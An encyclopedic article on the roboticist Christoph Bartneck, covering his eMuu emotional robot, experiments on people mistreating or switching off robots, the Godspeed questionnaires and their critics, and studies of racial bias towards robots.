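# Christoph Bartneck: From Design Research in Eindhoven to Human-Robot Interaction at Canterbury

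## Design training and the doctorate on an emotional robot, 1993–2002

Christoph Bartneck (born 1973) is a professor of computer science at the University of Canterbury in Christchurch, New Zealand. He trained as an industrial designer in Germany and earned his doctorate in Eindhoven, in the Netherlands, with a thesis about a robot that shows emotions. Most of his research since then has been about how people react to robots. He is probably best known among colleagues for the Godspeed questionnaires, five short rating scales for how people perceive a robot, and among the wider public for his catalogues of LEGO figures.

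| Dates | Post |
|---|---|
| March 1997 – February 1998 | Interface designer, LEGO, Billund, Denmark |
| April – August 1998 | Art director, Eagle River Interactive, Mountain View, California |
| August 1998 – August 2000 | Postgraduate student of user-system interaction, Eindhoven |
| September 2000 – August 2002 | Doctoral student, Philips Research, Eindhoven |
| September 2002 – December 2010 | Assistant professor of industrial design, Eindhoven University of Technology |
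| July – October 2004 and July – December 2006 | Visiting researcher, Advanced Telecommunications Research Institute International (ATR), Kyoto, Japan |
| February – March 2010 | Visiting associate professor, Nara Institute of Science and Technology, Japan |
| From December 2010 | Senior lecturer, then (December 2012) associate professor, Human Interface Technology Laboratory New Zealand (HIT Lab NZ), University of Canterbury |
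| From December 2021 | Associate professor, Office of the Vice Chancellor Research, then (August 2022) Department of Computer Science and Software Engineering, University of Canterbury |
| Since December 2024 | Full professor in the same department |

His field, human-robot interaction, draws on engineering, psychology and design to study how people perceive, use and respond to robots. Much of it concerns social robots, which engineers build to communicate with people by following human social conventions. These robots rely on anthropomorphism, the attribution of human form, traits or mental states to something nonhuman. For example, a driver who scolds a stalled car anthropomorphises it, usually without believing it can hear.

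Embodiment means the form in which an artificial character appears, here either a physical robot or a figure on a screen. Bartneck's doctorate was largely an attempt to find out whether people respond differently to the two. The question matters to designers because an animated figure has no motors or moving parts to build and maintain.

### From Hannover to Philips

From August 1993 to September 1997 Bartneck studied Industrial-Design-Informatik, a combination of industrial design and computing, at the Hochschule Hannover. He took on paid design work from early on, helping to develop a CD-ROM for the parliament of Lower Saxony in 1995 and co-founding a small firm, Quasar Information Design, that December. For his diploma project he went to LEGO in Billund, where he developed the concept for a CD-ROM to accompany a set called "Turbo Command". He started the LEGO job six months before finishing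 his degree, although some short biographies put it after his graduation. The thesis they date to 1997 was this diploma project.

After another five months in California, he moved to Eindhoven for a two-year postgraduate programme in user-system interaction, the design and testing of how people operate machines. It led to an engineering doctorate, a professional qualification separate from his later PhD. He had so far designed for screens. He turned towards robots through the programme's final project, on machines that express emotion, which he carried out at Philips Research from November 1999.

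Bartneck's thesis from that project, *Affective Expressions of Machines* (2000), reviewed the literature on emotional expression through speech, music and body language. He also built and tested a model of what makes such an expression convincing, but the data did not support it. In an experiment published a year later, *How convincing is Mr. Data's smile* (2001), he varied the emotion (happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, fear or disgust), what people knew about its source (a human or a machine), the medium (picture, sound or both) and the abstraction of the face (from natural to computer-rendered to "matrix").

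Only the type of emotion and the combination of sound with picture affected how convincing people found an expression. Abstraction did not, but it did affect distinctness, or how easily people told one expression from another. Finding no effect is weaker evidence than finding one, but the result suggested that a machine with a simple face could still be convincing, provided that its expressions were easy to tell apart. A robot with very few moving parts in its face was therefore a reasonable next step.

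### A character for the ambient intelligent home

Philips had its own reason to want one, since it was developing the idea of "ambient intelligence". Inventing Europe's *Personified environments* describes this as electronics that become small enough to disappear into clothing, furniture, walls and floors and that adapt to the wishes of the people around them. From 2001 Philips ran laboratories in Eindhoven to test such technology in home-like settings.

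A home of this kind has no obvious keyboard or screen, so its designers expected the inhabitants to speak to it. People are used to talking to somebody, though, so in his doctoral thesis, *eMuu*, Bartneck proposed a "Home Character" that would give the inhabitants a social partner to address and respond with natural feedback, including emotional expressions. The thesis starts with the work on convincing expressions and a review of earlier interface characters. It then lists requirements, describes a working character, and reports an experiment on whether the character's embodiment and expressions make the interaction more enjoyable.

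Bartneck wrote his thesis (2002) under the supervision of the Eindhoven psychologist Don Bouwhuis and Emile Aarts, who led much of Philips's work on ambient intelligence. He received the doctorate on 28 October 2002, several weeks after becoming an assistant professor.

Bartneck based the body of eMuu, short for "emotional Muu", on Muu, a robot that Michio Okada had developed at ATR in Japan. Okada, Sakamoto and Suzuki (2000), in *Muu*, presented the original at SIGGRAPH, the main computer graphics conference. Okada had observed that everyday conversation often serves to strengthen social bonds and adjust social distance, with the message itself secondary, so he gave Muu a humorous body to encourage such bonding. ATR's *Human Communication Science* describes Muu as one of a series of artificial agents with which the laboratory tried to reproduce the pleasure of casual chat. Bartneck added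 the emotional expressions and a practical purpose. He and Okada demonstrated eMuu at the Robo Festa in Osaka in 2001 and published together that year on "robotic user interfaces".

Muu's purpose was conversation, so it could succeed without accomplishing any task. A home character also has to carry out spoken requests, so even a charming one would be of limited use if it misheard its owner.

### How eMuu worked

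eMuu took speech as its input, computed an emotional state from what happened in the interaction, and showed that state on its face. The middle step used a simplified version of the OCC model, which takes its name from Ortony, Clore and Collins, who published it in 1988. By the early 2000s it had become the standard way to generate emotions for artificial characters.

The OCC model derives emotions from appraisal, a judgement of something as good or bad. A character judges events by whether they help or hinder its goals, actions (its own or somebody else's) by whether they meet or violate its standards, and objects by whether they suit or conflict with its attitudes. These judgements and their combinations produce 22 categories of emotion, half positive and half negative.

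Bartneck, Lyons and Saerbeck (2008), in *The Relationship Between Emotion Models and Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate the process with a bunch of bananas. (Michael Lyons worked at Ritsumeikan University in Kyoto, Martin Saerbeck at Philips Research and in Bartneck's department.) A user gives the bananas to a character whose designer has specified that it likes bananas, has the goal of staying alive and is on good terms with the user. The program then appraises the gift from four angles:

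- The user has lost some bananas, which produces pity.
- The character has gained them, which produces satisfaction.
- The user has acted better than the character's standards lead it to expect, which produces admiration.
- The bananas themselves produce love, a word that the OCC model, rather oddly, applies only to objects.

The program then computes an intensity for each emotion. The intensity is the desirability of an event, the praiseworthiness of an action or the appealingness of an object. Desirability depends partly on the character's hierarchy of goals, so downloading a complete music album is more desirable than downloading one song from it.

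eMuu could use only a fraction of this machinery. Its face had two degrees of freedom, meaning two independent movements. Bartneck therefore cut the emotion model down until its categories matched the available expressions one to one. The face could not blend emotions either, so it displayed whichever was strongest. The simplification has a respectable defence, which is that a character gains nothing from emotions it cannot show. Ortony himself later proposed ten categories for believable characters in place of 22, and his shorter list leaves out every emotion that requires a model of what the user wants.

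### The experiment on enjoyment

Bartneck ran an experiment for his thesis to test whether the finished character's embodiment and emotional expressiveness affected how much people enjoyed interacting with it. He presented the work in *Interacting with an embodied emotional character* (Bartneck, 2003) at a conference on the design of pleasurable products.

Bartneck and colleagues later summarised the 2003 paper as showing that a robot face with only two degrees of freedom can show a good number of emotional expressions, and that these make the interaction "more enjoyable".

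That supports only part of the case for a home character. People who enjoy a character in an experiment may enjoy it less when they live with it every day, and even a character they like has to understand what they say.

On embodiment, the same three authors cite a 2004 study in which Bartneck and two other colleagues found no significant difference between how people perceived emotions on a robot and on a screen character. The lack of a significant difference does not prove that robot and screen are equal, and the finding concerns how people read an expression, not whether they enjoy dealing with a physical body more.

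### What the OCC model leaves out

Bartneck was critical of his own emotion model from early on. In *Integrating the OCC Model of Emotions in Embodied Characters* (2002), published in the year of his thesis, he warned developers who believed that the OCC model was all they would ever need, and listed a history function and a personality among its missing features. He developed this criticism in his 2008 paper with Lyons and Saerbeck.

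The most obvious gap in the original OCC model is the lack of a history function. If a user gives the character one banana after another, each should please it a little less, but the model describes no memory that would produce this effect. Bartneck and colleagues suggest counting recent bananas. The more the character has just received, the higher the estimated likelihood of another and the lower its desirability. After a pause, the estimated likelihood gradually returns to its default value. It must not fall below that value, or the next banana would make the character absurdly happy.

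World knowledge was a much harder problem, and they considered it the model's main limitation. Somebody has to supply every goal, standard and attitude the program uses to appraise things. A designer can list every event and its emotional meaning for a small artificial world, but not for everything that might happen in a user's home, where eMuu was supposed to work. Abstraction helps only somewhat (bananas, bread and coconuts all count as food). In 2008 the large hand-built databases of common sense, of which Cyc was the best known, were still far from complete. Language models have since made such general knowledge much easier to obtain, so this objection is probably more dated than the others.

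Even a correct emotional state must still be expressed on the face. Bartneck and colleagues compared the OCC model's emotion categories with six basic facial expressions: happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise. All 11 positive categories map to the same smile. The 11 negative categories share four expressions, and surprise matches no category because it is not an emotion in the OCC model. People can recover some of the lost detail from context. They may read a mother's smile as pride when her son receives a degree and as love when she turns to her husband.

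The version of the paper that Bartneck and colleagues posted in 2017 also lists a step in which a new emotion combines with the character's existing state, but they do not work out how. The robot's behaviour also has to match the emotion, since an angry face is hard to believe on a robot that keeps cooperating. Where theory gives no guidance on how an emotion should change an action, the developer has to invent a rule and may build personal bias into it.

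Their last concern was that users assume a machine which expresses emotions can also recognise and understand them, which the robots of the time could not do. Very realistic faces made this problem worse and risked seeming eerie. Bartneck and colleagues saw the most promise in robots with many facial movements and a cartoon-like appearance, which would be expressive without suggesting a human mind. eMuu had a cartoon-like appearance but only two facial movements.

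## Assistant professor at Eindhoven, 2002–2010: robot experiments and the Godspeed questionnaires

As an assistant professor in Eindhoven's Department of Industrial Design, Bartneck taught design students unlikely subjects such as machine learning and geometry. Many of these students were participants or co-authors in his research.

He worked with his colleague Jun Hu on interactive films, robot abuse and citation patterns. He and Matthias Rauterberg argued in *Nature* that the physics Nobel should favour inventions. With Loe Feijs and the doctoral student Omar Mubin, he developed ROILA, an artificial language that software can recognise more easily than spoken English. A talking character for the home, like his earlier eMuu, would have needed such a language.

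He also visited ATR for research in 2004 and 2006. His main partners in Japan were Takayuki Kanda of ATR, Hiroshi Ishiguro, who builds androids that can briefly pass for human, and Tatsuya Nomura of Ryukoku University, who studies attitudes towards robots. In *Cultural Differences in Attitudes Towards Robots* (2005), Bartneck, Nomura, Kanda and two others tested the common belief that the Japanese are unusually fond of robots by giving 208 people of six nationalities a questionnaire on negative attitudes. The Americans were the least negative and the Mexicans the most. The Japanese were not especially positive, and they were significantly more negative than the Americans about interacting with robots. Most participants were university students and only 16 were Mexican, so the ranking of countries is weak evidence, though the result for Japan is still a useful check on the stereotype.

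In the United States, Bartneck worked with Jodi Forlizzi, a design researcher at Carnegie Mellon University. Their paper *A Design-Centred Framework for Social Human-Robot Interaction* (2004) defined a social robot as an autonomous or semi-autonomous robot that follows the behavioural norms its human partners expect. Bartneck's best-known experiments from Eindhoven tested whether people, in turn, follow social norms when they deal with a robot.

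### Shocks, a hammer and an off switch

Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass had proposed in the 1990s that people treat computers and other media much as they treat other people, a claim known as the Media Equation. Bartneck looked for its limits in situations where people harm a robot.

He started with Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter told participants to give a learner increasingly strong electric shocks. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. In *Robot Abuse*, Bartneck, Rosalia and colleagues (2005) put a robot in the learner's place. *Exploring the abuse of robots* (Bartneck and Hu, 2008) describes the study at greater length. Twenty students and employees of the university each taught the robot word combinations and shocked it for every mistake, adding 15 volts each time. The robot shook its arms, begged them to stop and refused to go on. If a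 participant wanted to quit, the experimenter urged them up to three times to continue.

All 20 participants gave the robot the maximum shock of 450 volts. In the version of Milgram's experiment that Bartneck copied, 40% did so, and the average last shock was 315 volts. People probably do have fewer scruples about shocking a robot, but the comparison is loose because Bartneck and Hu took the human figures from Milgram's book, so the groups also differed in country and decade. Because everybody reached the maximum, the experiment could not distinguish participants who felt nothing from those who were close to refusing.

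In the next experiment, reported in *To kill a mockingbird robot*, Bartneck, Verbunt and colleagues (2007) gave 25 design students a flashlight and a small crawling robot that moved towards light. The "smart" version had two sensitive light sensors. The "stupid" version had one sensor turned down to its minimum, which made the robot wander about. After three minutes, regardless of how the robot had behaved, a computer announced that it had not evolved enough intelligence. The experimenter then gave the participant a hammer and told them to kill the robot before it could pass on its genes.

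Participants hit the stupid robot 9.6 times on average and the smart one 3.4 times. They may have been reluctant to kill something that seemed more alive, or they may have believed it was alive and killed it with one hard blow to spare it suffering, which would leave few hits and many pieces. The videos showed such blows as well as series of gradually stronger taps. The number of hits did not correlate significantly with the number of pieces, and skill with a hammer seemed to matter too. Some participants may also have thought the smart robot was more expensive. Bartneck and colleagues raised most of these problems, and concluded only that the robot's intelligence had affected what people did to it.

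They had also wanted to measure how long people hesitated before the first blow, but the camera failed to record sound. They could not recruit more participants because the earlier participants had destroyed all the robots.

Having people switch a robot off instead of hitting it with a hammer avoids the expense and the question of how well they handle a hammer. In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007) used the iCat, a 38-centimetre robot from Philips Research with a movable, cat-like face. The title comes from the song that the computer HAL sings in *2001: A Space Odyssey* as an astronaut shuts it down. Bartneck presented this study and the hammer study at the 2007 ACM/IEEE International Conference on Human-Robot Interaction (HRI).

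Each participant spent eight minutes playing Mastermind, a game of working out a hidden combination of colours, on the same side as the iCat robot. The experimenters varied the robot's intelligence and agreeableness, with different people in each of the four conditions. An intelligent robot made good suggestions and an unintelligent one made poor ones. An agreeable robot politely asked whether it could make a suggestion, while a disagreeable one insisted that it was its turn.

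Participants knew from the start that they would have to switch the robot off at the end, which would erase its memory and personality forever. When the order came over a walkie-talkie, the robot begged to stay on. As participants turned the dial to switch it off, its speech slowed down, like HAL's in the film 2001. Nobody pressed participants further, so they were free to leave the robot running. Hesitation was the time from the order until the dial reached "off".

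Of the 49 participants, seven were excluded because a software error repeatedly gave them the same puzzle, and four because of irregularities in the procedure. The remaining 38 all switched the robot off.

| Robot | Participants | Mean hesitation (seconds) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent, agreeable | 8 | 34.5 | 23.1 |
| Intelligent, disagreeable | 8 | 15.3 | 8.9 |
| Unintelligent, agreeable | 11 | 17.7 | 17.3 |
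| Unintelligent, disagreeable | 11 | 11.8 | 6.1 |

Intelligence (p = .048) and agreeableness (p = .015) had statistically significant effects on hesitation. The first result only just passes the usual .05 threshold, and with eight people in a group, one or two very slow participants can change the average a lot. Bartneck and colleagues themselves advised great care in interpreting the numbers.

In every condition, participants took less than two seconds on average to turn the dial, so almost all of their hesitation came before they had done anything to the robot, while it was pleading with them.

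Bartneck and colleagues argued that switching a robot off can only be bad for it if it is to some degree alive, so people who hesitate must see some life in it. That seems too quick. People may hesitate before deleting a file that took years to write, and nobody thinks the file is alive. They may also want to hear what the robot says next, find it rude to interrupt a helpful partner, or wonder whether the experimenter really means it. The study does show that a robot's manner and competence can change how people treat it, which is useful to know when designing one. To find out whether they think it is alive, somebody has to ask them, and none of these three experiments included such a question. (Bartneck returned to the mistreatment of robots at Canterbury, in studies of robot bullying.)

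### The Godspeed questionnaires

Robot builders usually wrote their own questionnaires, and nobody had checked whether the questions measured what they were supposed to. Researchers also couldn't compare results between laboratories, because two laboratories that both reported on "human-likeness", for example, might have asked quite different things. *Measurement instruments for the anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence, and perceived safety of robots* (Bartneck, Croft and Kulic, 2009) offered a standard set of questionnaires, called "Godspeed" to wish robot makers well in developing their robots. Susana Zoghbi, the fourth author, worked with Elizabeth Croft at the University of British Columbia. Dana Kulić was at the University of Tokyo, and ATR's robotics laboratories supported the work.

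Bartneck and his co-authors chose five concepts they had needed in their own research, rather than deriving them from a theory of how people perceive robots. They looked for existing questionnaires on each concept and converted these into a common format, the semantic differential, in which participants mark a point from 1 to 5 between two opposite words. On a Likert scale, the usual alternative, participants rate how far they agree with a statement such as "I like ice cream". Some people tend to agree with whatever they read, and word pairs may reduce this bias. With a common format, participants also have to learn only one way of answering.

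The paper reports Cronbach's alpha for each scale to show that its items belong together. This coefficient, normally between 0 and 1, measures how consistently the items of a questionnaire vary together. The authors took 0.7 as the minimum.

| Scale | Word pairs | Cronbach's alpha reported in 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism | Fake/natural, machinelike/humanlike, unconscious/conscious, artificial/lifelike, moving rigidly/moving elegantly | 0.86 to 0.93 |
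| Animacy (seeming alive) | Dead/alive, stagnant/lively, mechanical/organic, artificial/lifelike, inert/interactive, apathetic/responsive | 0.70 |
| Likeability | Dislike/like, unfriendly/friendly, unkind/kind, unpleasant/pleasant, awful/nice | 0.84 to 0.92 |
| Perceived intelligence | Incompetent/competent, ignorant/knowledgeable, irresponsible/responsible, unintelligent/intelligent, foolish/sensible | 0.75 to 0.77 |
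| Perceived safety | Anxious/relaxed, agitated/calm, quiescent/surprised | None for this version; 0.91 for an earlier one |

Scoring is simple. Suppose that four people rate a robot's likeability as follows (these ratings are invented):

| Person | Dislike/like | Unfriendly/friendly | Unkind/kind | Unpleasant/pleasant | Awful/nice | Total | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 21 | 4.2 |
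| B | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 16 | 3.2 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 12 | 2.4 |
| D | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 23 | 4.6 |

Each person's score is the mean of their five ratings, and the robot's score is the mean of those four scores, 3.6. For k items, the formula for alpha is

alpha = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the totals)

The variances of the five columns add up to 6.0, and the variance of the totals is 24.7. Alpha is therefore 5/4 × (1 − 6.0/24.7), or about 0.95. It is high because people who rate one pair high tend to rate the others high, which spreads out the totals. If the items were unrelated, the variance of the totals would be about equal to the sum of the item variances, and alpha would be close to zero.

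Bartneck and colleagues recommended using Godspeed scores only for comparison, for instance between two versions of one robot, because culture, personality and experience with robots all affect the ratings. They also expected the same experiment to give different results twenty years later, as people got used to robots.

The evidence for the scales was uneven from the start. Only one study supported the animacy scale, with an alpha of 0.702. One of the alphas for perceived intelligence, 0.769, matches the value from the hammer experiment, which used only four of the scale's five word pairs. Even a high alpha shows only that the items in a scale go together, not what they measure.

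The perceived safety scale had the best outside evidence. Sixteen people watched a robot arm move at three speeds, and the faster it moved, the more anxious, agitated and surprised they said they were. Participants use this scale to rate their own feelings, whereas they use the other scales to rate the robot. Its last pair of words runs in the opposite direction from the other two, with the calm answer at the low end, so averaging the three ratings without reversing that pair gives a misleading score.

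### Criticism and alternatives

Bartneck and his co-authors acknowledged as a weakness that the pair artificial/lifelike appears under both anthropomorphism and animacy. They thought some overlap was natural, since being alive is part of being humanlike, and recommended checking the correlation between the two scales whenever a study used both.

Ho and MacDorman (2010), in *Revisiting the uncanny valley theory*, found much more overlap between the scales. When people rated humanlike characters, the scores for anthropomorphism, animacy and likeability correlated at 0.67 to 0.89. Correlations that strong suggest that the three scales may largely measure one thing, perhaps a general good impression. Karl MacDorman had some reason to examine the scales closely, because the Godspeed paper had used his single question on human-likeness as its example of a naive questionnaire.

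This is especially a problem for research on the uncanny valley, the idea that people like robots more as they become more humanlike, until a nearly human robot suddenly repels them. To test the idea, a researcher has to plot liking against human-likeness. If the two scales are correlated because of how the questions are worded, the valley may not appear. Ho and MacDorman therefore developed separate measures of humanness, eeriness and attractiveness. The HRI Scale Database's *Uncanny Valley Effect* (2025) lists the current version, which has 18 items.

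In 2017, Carpinella, Wyman, Perez and Stroessner presented another alternative, *The Robotic Social Attributes Scale* (RoSAS), at the HRI conference. They started with the Godspeed items and psychological research on how people judge each other, then used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which items group together, to decide what the scales should be. The resulting 18 items are grouped under warmth, competence and discomfort. Bartneck and his colleagues had instead chosen the Godspeed concepts first and then collected items for each. According to *Godspeed scale* (2024), an entry in George Mason University's HRI Scale Database, the Godspeed paper reports reliability but no test of factor structure or validity. That criticism is slightly too harsh for the perceived safety scale, given the experiment with the robot arm, but fair for the other four.

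Bartneck and Astrid Weiss, of the Vienna University of Technology, replied to Ho and MacDorman in *Meta Analysis Of The Usage Of The Godspeed Questionnaire Series* (2015), a review of how researchers had used the scales. They objected that Ho and MacDorman had shown people video clips of animated characters and robots, when the scales were meant for actual robots. They also cited a 2014 study in which the anthropomorphism scale agreed with two other measures of the same concept.

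The objection about video is reasonable, but it does not explain why the correlations should be much weaker with a robot in the room. Agreement with other measures of anthropomorphism also does not show that the scale is distinct from likeability. On the main point, Ho and MacDorman seem to have the stronger argument. The overlap is probably acceptable for a researcher who only wants to know whether people like one robot better than another, but it is a problem for one who claims that a robot's human-likeness makes people like it.

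### How researchers have used the scales

The questionnaires remained popular despite the criticism. Weiss and Bartneck counted 160 citations on Google Scholar as of October 2014, more than any paper from the HRI conference had received by then, but they added that this did not make the questionnaires the best instrument.

Of the studies Weiss and Bartneck could examine, 75 mentioned the questionnaires without using them and 69 used them in an experiment. These 69 studies involved 35 different robots. NAO, a small commercial humanoid used in 18 studies, was the only one that several research groups had used often. Only 43 publications gave the means and standard deviations needed for a statistical comparison. Weiss and Bartneck had planned such a comparison but had to give it up, so five years after the Godspeed paper its main purpose was still largely unfulfilled. Researchers now shared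 a questionnaire, but their robots, tasks and ways of reporting results still differed too much for their results to be compared.

They also found that researchers often misused the scales. Some changed the five-point scales to seven or ten points. Nine studies gave participants the questionnaire both before and after they met the robot, although it measures their impression of a particular robot, which they could hardly have formed beforehand. In five of the NAO studies, a hidden operator controlled the robot, so participants who rated its intelligence may have been rating the operator's.

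In one NAO study, participants thought the robot more intelligent when it played a doctor than when it played a patient. In another, people who had already interacted with a NAO rated its intelligence lower than newcomers did. Other results contradicted each other, particularly on whether the robot's behaviour or its task had more influence on the ratings.

The questionnaires probably succeeded in part because they are free and easy to find. The 2009 paper included a Japanese version and asked other researchers to send in translations, which Bartneck collected on his website. By 2015 the questionnaires were available in nine languages, including English. *Godspeed Questionnaire Series* (Bartneck, 2023) contains translations into 19 languages, published so that researchers could cite the exact wording they had used. The wording matters because "quiescent" and "apathetic" are difficult words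 even for many English speakers, and a translator has to decide what they mean. Only two of the 18 NAO studies had reported which language their participants read.

In a small study by Tarlan and Erdal (2024), *How Can I Assist You Today?*, ten students at Sabancı University in Turkey asked a NAO robot and an on-screen human figure for advice. Both generated their answers with the language model GPT-3, so the comparison was mainly about embodiment, the subject of Bartneck's thesis. The students liked the robot better (4.74 against 3.88 out of 5), but their ratings of anthropomorphism did not differ significantly.

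Tarlan and Erdal left the duplicate artificial/lifelike pair out of the animacy scale, and the scale's alpha was only 0.30 for the robot and 0.38 for the figure. They considered the questionnaire reliable because alpha for all the items together was above 0.8. But alpha tends to rise with the number of items, and a high value across four scales doesn't show whether animacy works as a scale of its own. Ten people are also too few to show that it fails. Another problem was that the language model was instructed to want people to see it as natural, humanlike, conscious, lifelike and elegant, which are nearly all the positive ends of the anthropomorphism scale.

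### Design and science

Bartneck's 2009 essay *Notes on design and science in the HCI community*, in the journal *Design Issues*, places such disputes in a wider context. Designers, engineers and scientists all publish in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers. Bartneck argued that designers and scientists judge work by different standards. Roughly, a scientific study is good if its claims are well supported and other people can check them, while a design is good if it suits the people and situation it is for, even if it proves nothing general.

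By this argument, a designer and a psychologist could disagree about the Godspeed questionnaires and both be right. A designer with only a few days to choose between two robot faces needs a quick indication of which is better. A psychologist would consider the questionnaires unfinished until someone shows that the five scales measure five different things.

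## Research and posts at the University of Canterbury since 2010

Bartneck moved to Christchurch in December 2010 to become senior lecturer and director of postgraduate studies at the HIT Lab NZ. He left the laboratory in 2021 and is now a full professor in the Department of Computer Science and Software Engineering. Many online biographies are out of date. The biography on his own site lists him as a professor in the department, but edX's *Christoph Bartneck* still lists him as an associate professor at the HIT Lab NZ, and The Conversation's *Christoph Bartneck* gives the right department but his old rank.

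At Canterbury, Bartneck worked mainly with psychologists and with doctoral students, who stayed with one subject for years, whereas many of his co-authors in Eindhoven had been design students. His entry in dblp, a computer science bibliography, shows how they divided the field. Jakub Złotowski studied anthropomorphism. One of his experiments used the inversion effect, the finding that people recognise a human figure much less easily when it is upside down. He found the effect for humanoid robots too, so people may process a robot's body partly as they would a person's.

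Eduardo Sandoval studied reciprocity by having people play games from economics with robots. In the ultimatum game, for instance, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Sandoval also investigated whether a robot could bribe a person.

Merel Keijsers took up the abuse of robots, which Bartneck had studied in Eindhoven, and connected it with whether people see a mind in the robot. She first made this connection in *Mindless Robots get Bullied* (2018) and later studied whether people who see a mind in a robot also think it has a right to protection.

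Kumar Yogeeswaran, a psychologist and lecturer at Canterbury, became Bartneck's main partner in the group's most widely reported study. Scoop (2018) describes him as an expert on diversity and social identity, and he knew how to measure prejudices that people do not admit to.

### Robots and racism

In *Robots and racism* (Bartneck, Yogeeswaran and colleagues, 2018), researchers from four universities investigated whether people see robots as having a race and treat them accordingly. One of them, Friederike Eyssel of Bielefeld University, had already found a similar effect with nationality, which she describes in *Robots and Racism* (Bartneck, 2019), an episode of Bartneck's podcast. German participants all saw the same picture of a robot but rated it more favourably when it had a German name and came from Germany than when it had a Turkish name and came from Istanbul.

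Eyssel had asked for ratings, and people who give ratings have time to consider how they will look. For the new study, Bartneck and his colleagues therefore chose a task that leaves them very little time. Josh Correll and colleagues had developed it after New York police shot Amadou Diallo, a Black immigrant who was pulling out his wallet. Addison, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2019), in *Robots Can Be More Than Black And White*, give the steps of the version with robots:

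1. The participant, who plays a police officer, looks at a fixation mark for half a second.
2. One to four empty scenes appear for a random time, so that the participant cannot predict when the target will come.
3. A figure appears in the scene for 850 milliseconds, holding either a gun or a harmless object such as a soda can.
4. The participant presses one key to shoot or another to hold fire.
5. The screen shows for two seconds how well the participant did.

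The experimenters measure accuracy and, for correct answers, reaction time. Shooter bias is an interaction between the figure's race and the object in its hand. A participant with this bias shoots an armed Black figure faster than an armed White one, but takes longer to decide not to shoot an unarmed Black figure than an unarmed White one. Someone who only reacted more slowly to dark figures would be slower whether or not the figure was armed.

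Bartneck and colleagues used pictures of the NAO robot, which is normally white plastic. They recoloured it with the skin tones of an African and a Caucasian woman from a professional photograph, so both versions had a human colour. They mixed these with Correll's original pictures of Black and White men and ran the task online with participants in the United States.

The reaction times showed a shooter bias towards both people and robots. A separate sample was asked only to identify the robots' race. Just 11.3% chose "Does not apply" for the Black robot and 7.5% for the White one, according to a passage from the paper quoted by The Next Web (2018). In an interview with Ackerman (2018), *Humans Show Racial Bias Towards Robots of Different Colors*, Bartneck conceded that the question suggests a robot can have a race. He put more weight on the reaction times, which he called a clear indication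 of racism towards Black people.

That is a stronger conclusion than the task supports. Correll had found the same bias in Black participants, which Yogeeswaran takes as a sign that the bias may come from stereotypes everybody in a culture knows. A person can know a stereotype and be slowed down by it without believing it. The experiment does suggest that a few hundred milliseconds are enough for people to apply such associations to a machine that obviously has no ancestry.

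### The priming objection

Ogunyale, Bryant and Howard (2018), in *Does Removing Stereotype Priming Remove Bias?*, objected that the experiment had primed participants to think about race. Before the task, participants had classified the robots as Black or White and answered questions about their attitudes to Black and White Americans. Bartneck told Ackerman that race never came up during the main part of the study, but that does not answer the objection, which is about what happened before the main part.

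Ogunyale and colleagues ran their own study without such questions. They showed 198 people videos of a small humanoid robot, either black or white, and asked which emotion its movements expressed and how strongly. The robot's colour made no significant difference. They concluded that people who have not been primed judge a robot by its behaviour.

Their result is hard to compare with those from the shooter task. Naming an emotion without time pressure is very different from deciding within a second whether to shoot, and each participant saw only one colour of robot. Their study also had no primed group, so they could not show that priming would have changed anything.

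Addison, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck tested the objection more directly. They removed the pictures of people, moved the questions about the robots' race to the end and dropped the attitude questions. They recruited 113 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and kept the 106 who got at least 80% of the trials right. The average reaction times, in milliseconds, were:

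| Object in hand | Robot | First 64 trials | Second 64 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun | Black | 581 | 581 |
| Gun | White | 582 | 580 |
| Harmless object | Black | 638 | 627 |
| Harmless object | White | 633 | 619 |

Participants took five to eight milliseconds longer to spare an unarmed Black robot than an unarmed White one (p < .001). They shot armed robots equally fast whatever their colour (p = .89), and there was no bias in their errors. The overall interaction was significant (p = .008). So without the earlier questions, the bias remained, but only for unarmed robots.

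Addison and colleagues thought priming was ruled out. That is mostly fair, but their opening questionnaire asked participants for their own race, and even a small reminder could matter. *From Human Bias to Robot Choice* (2025), a study of how racial priming affects which robot people select, cites Steele and Aronson's finding that priming African American identity before a test lowered performance.

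A soda can or a remote control may also stand out less against a dark hand than against a light one, and a difference of five to eight milliseconds is small enough for this to matter. Addison and colleagues suggested repeating the task with blue, green or red robots, which would help to separate the effect of race from that of colour.

### Adding a brown robot

In a second experiment, Addison and colleagues added a brown skin tone and two more robots, the humanoid InMoov and the toy Robosapien. They analysed data from 312 people, each of whom saw one type of robot in all three colours. The interaction between colour and object was not significant for reaction times (p = .073) or errors (p = .619). It was also absent for NAO alone, the robot for which they had found the bias before.

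They suspected that the brown robot had made the difference, and that more variety among robots might therefore reduce racial bias towards them. Yogeeswaran suggested in the podcast that people compare groups, so a third group changes how they see the first two. The brown robot may also have evoked several stereotypes at once. Participants most often took it for Latino, but only 29% did so. The Black robot had also become more ambiguous, with 28% identifying it as Black, compared with 47% in the first experiment.

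Little evidence supports this appealing idea. In earlier research with pictures of people, the bias against Black men had persisted when Latino and Asian men were added. Besides adding the brown robot, the second experiment used new pictures and a shorter task, with 10 trials per participant for each combination of colour and object instead of 32. This made each person's average less precise and a difference of a few milliseconds easier to miss. Addison and colleagues had checked that the length of the task did not alter the bias through fatigue, but that check did not address the loss of precision.

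Some bias remained. Participants took about ten milliseconds longer to spare an unarmed Black Robosapien than a White or brown one, a significant difference that the paper mentions only in a footnote. It would be fairer to say that the bias became weaker and less consistent, for reasons nobody has yet isolated.

The experiment was also meant to test whether the bias grows as robots become more humanlike, but it could not, because participants gave the three robots similar scores on the Godspeed anthropomorphism scale. Either they found the toy as humanlike as the other two robots, or the scale did not detect a difference.

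### Reception at the HRI conference

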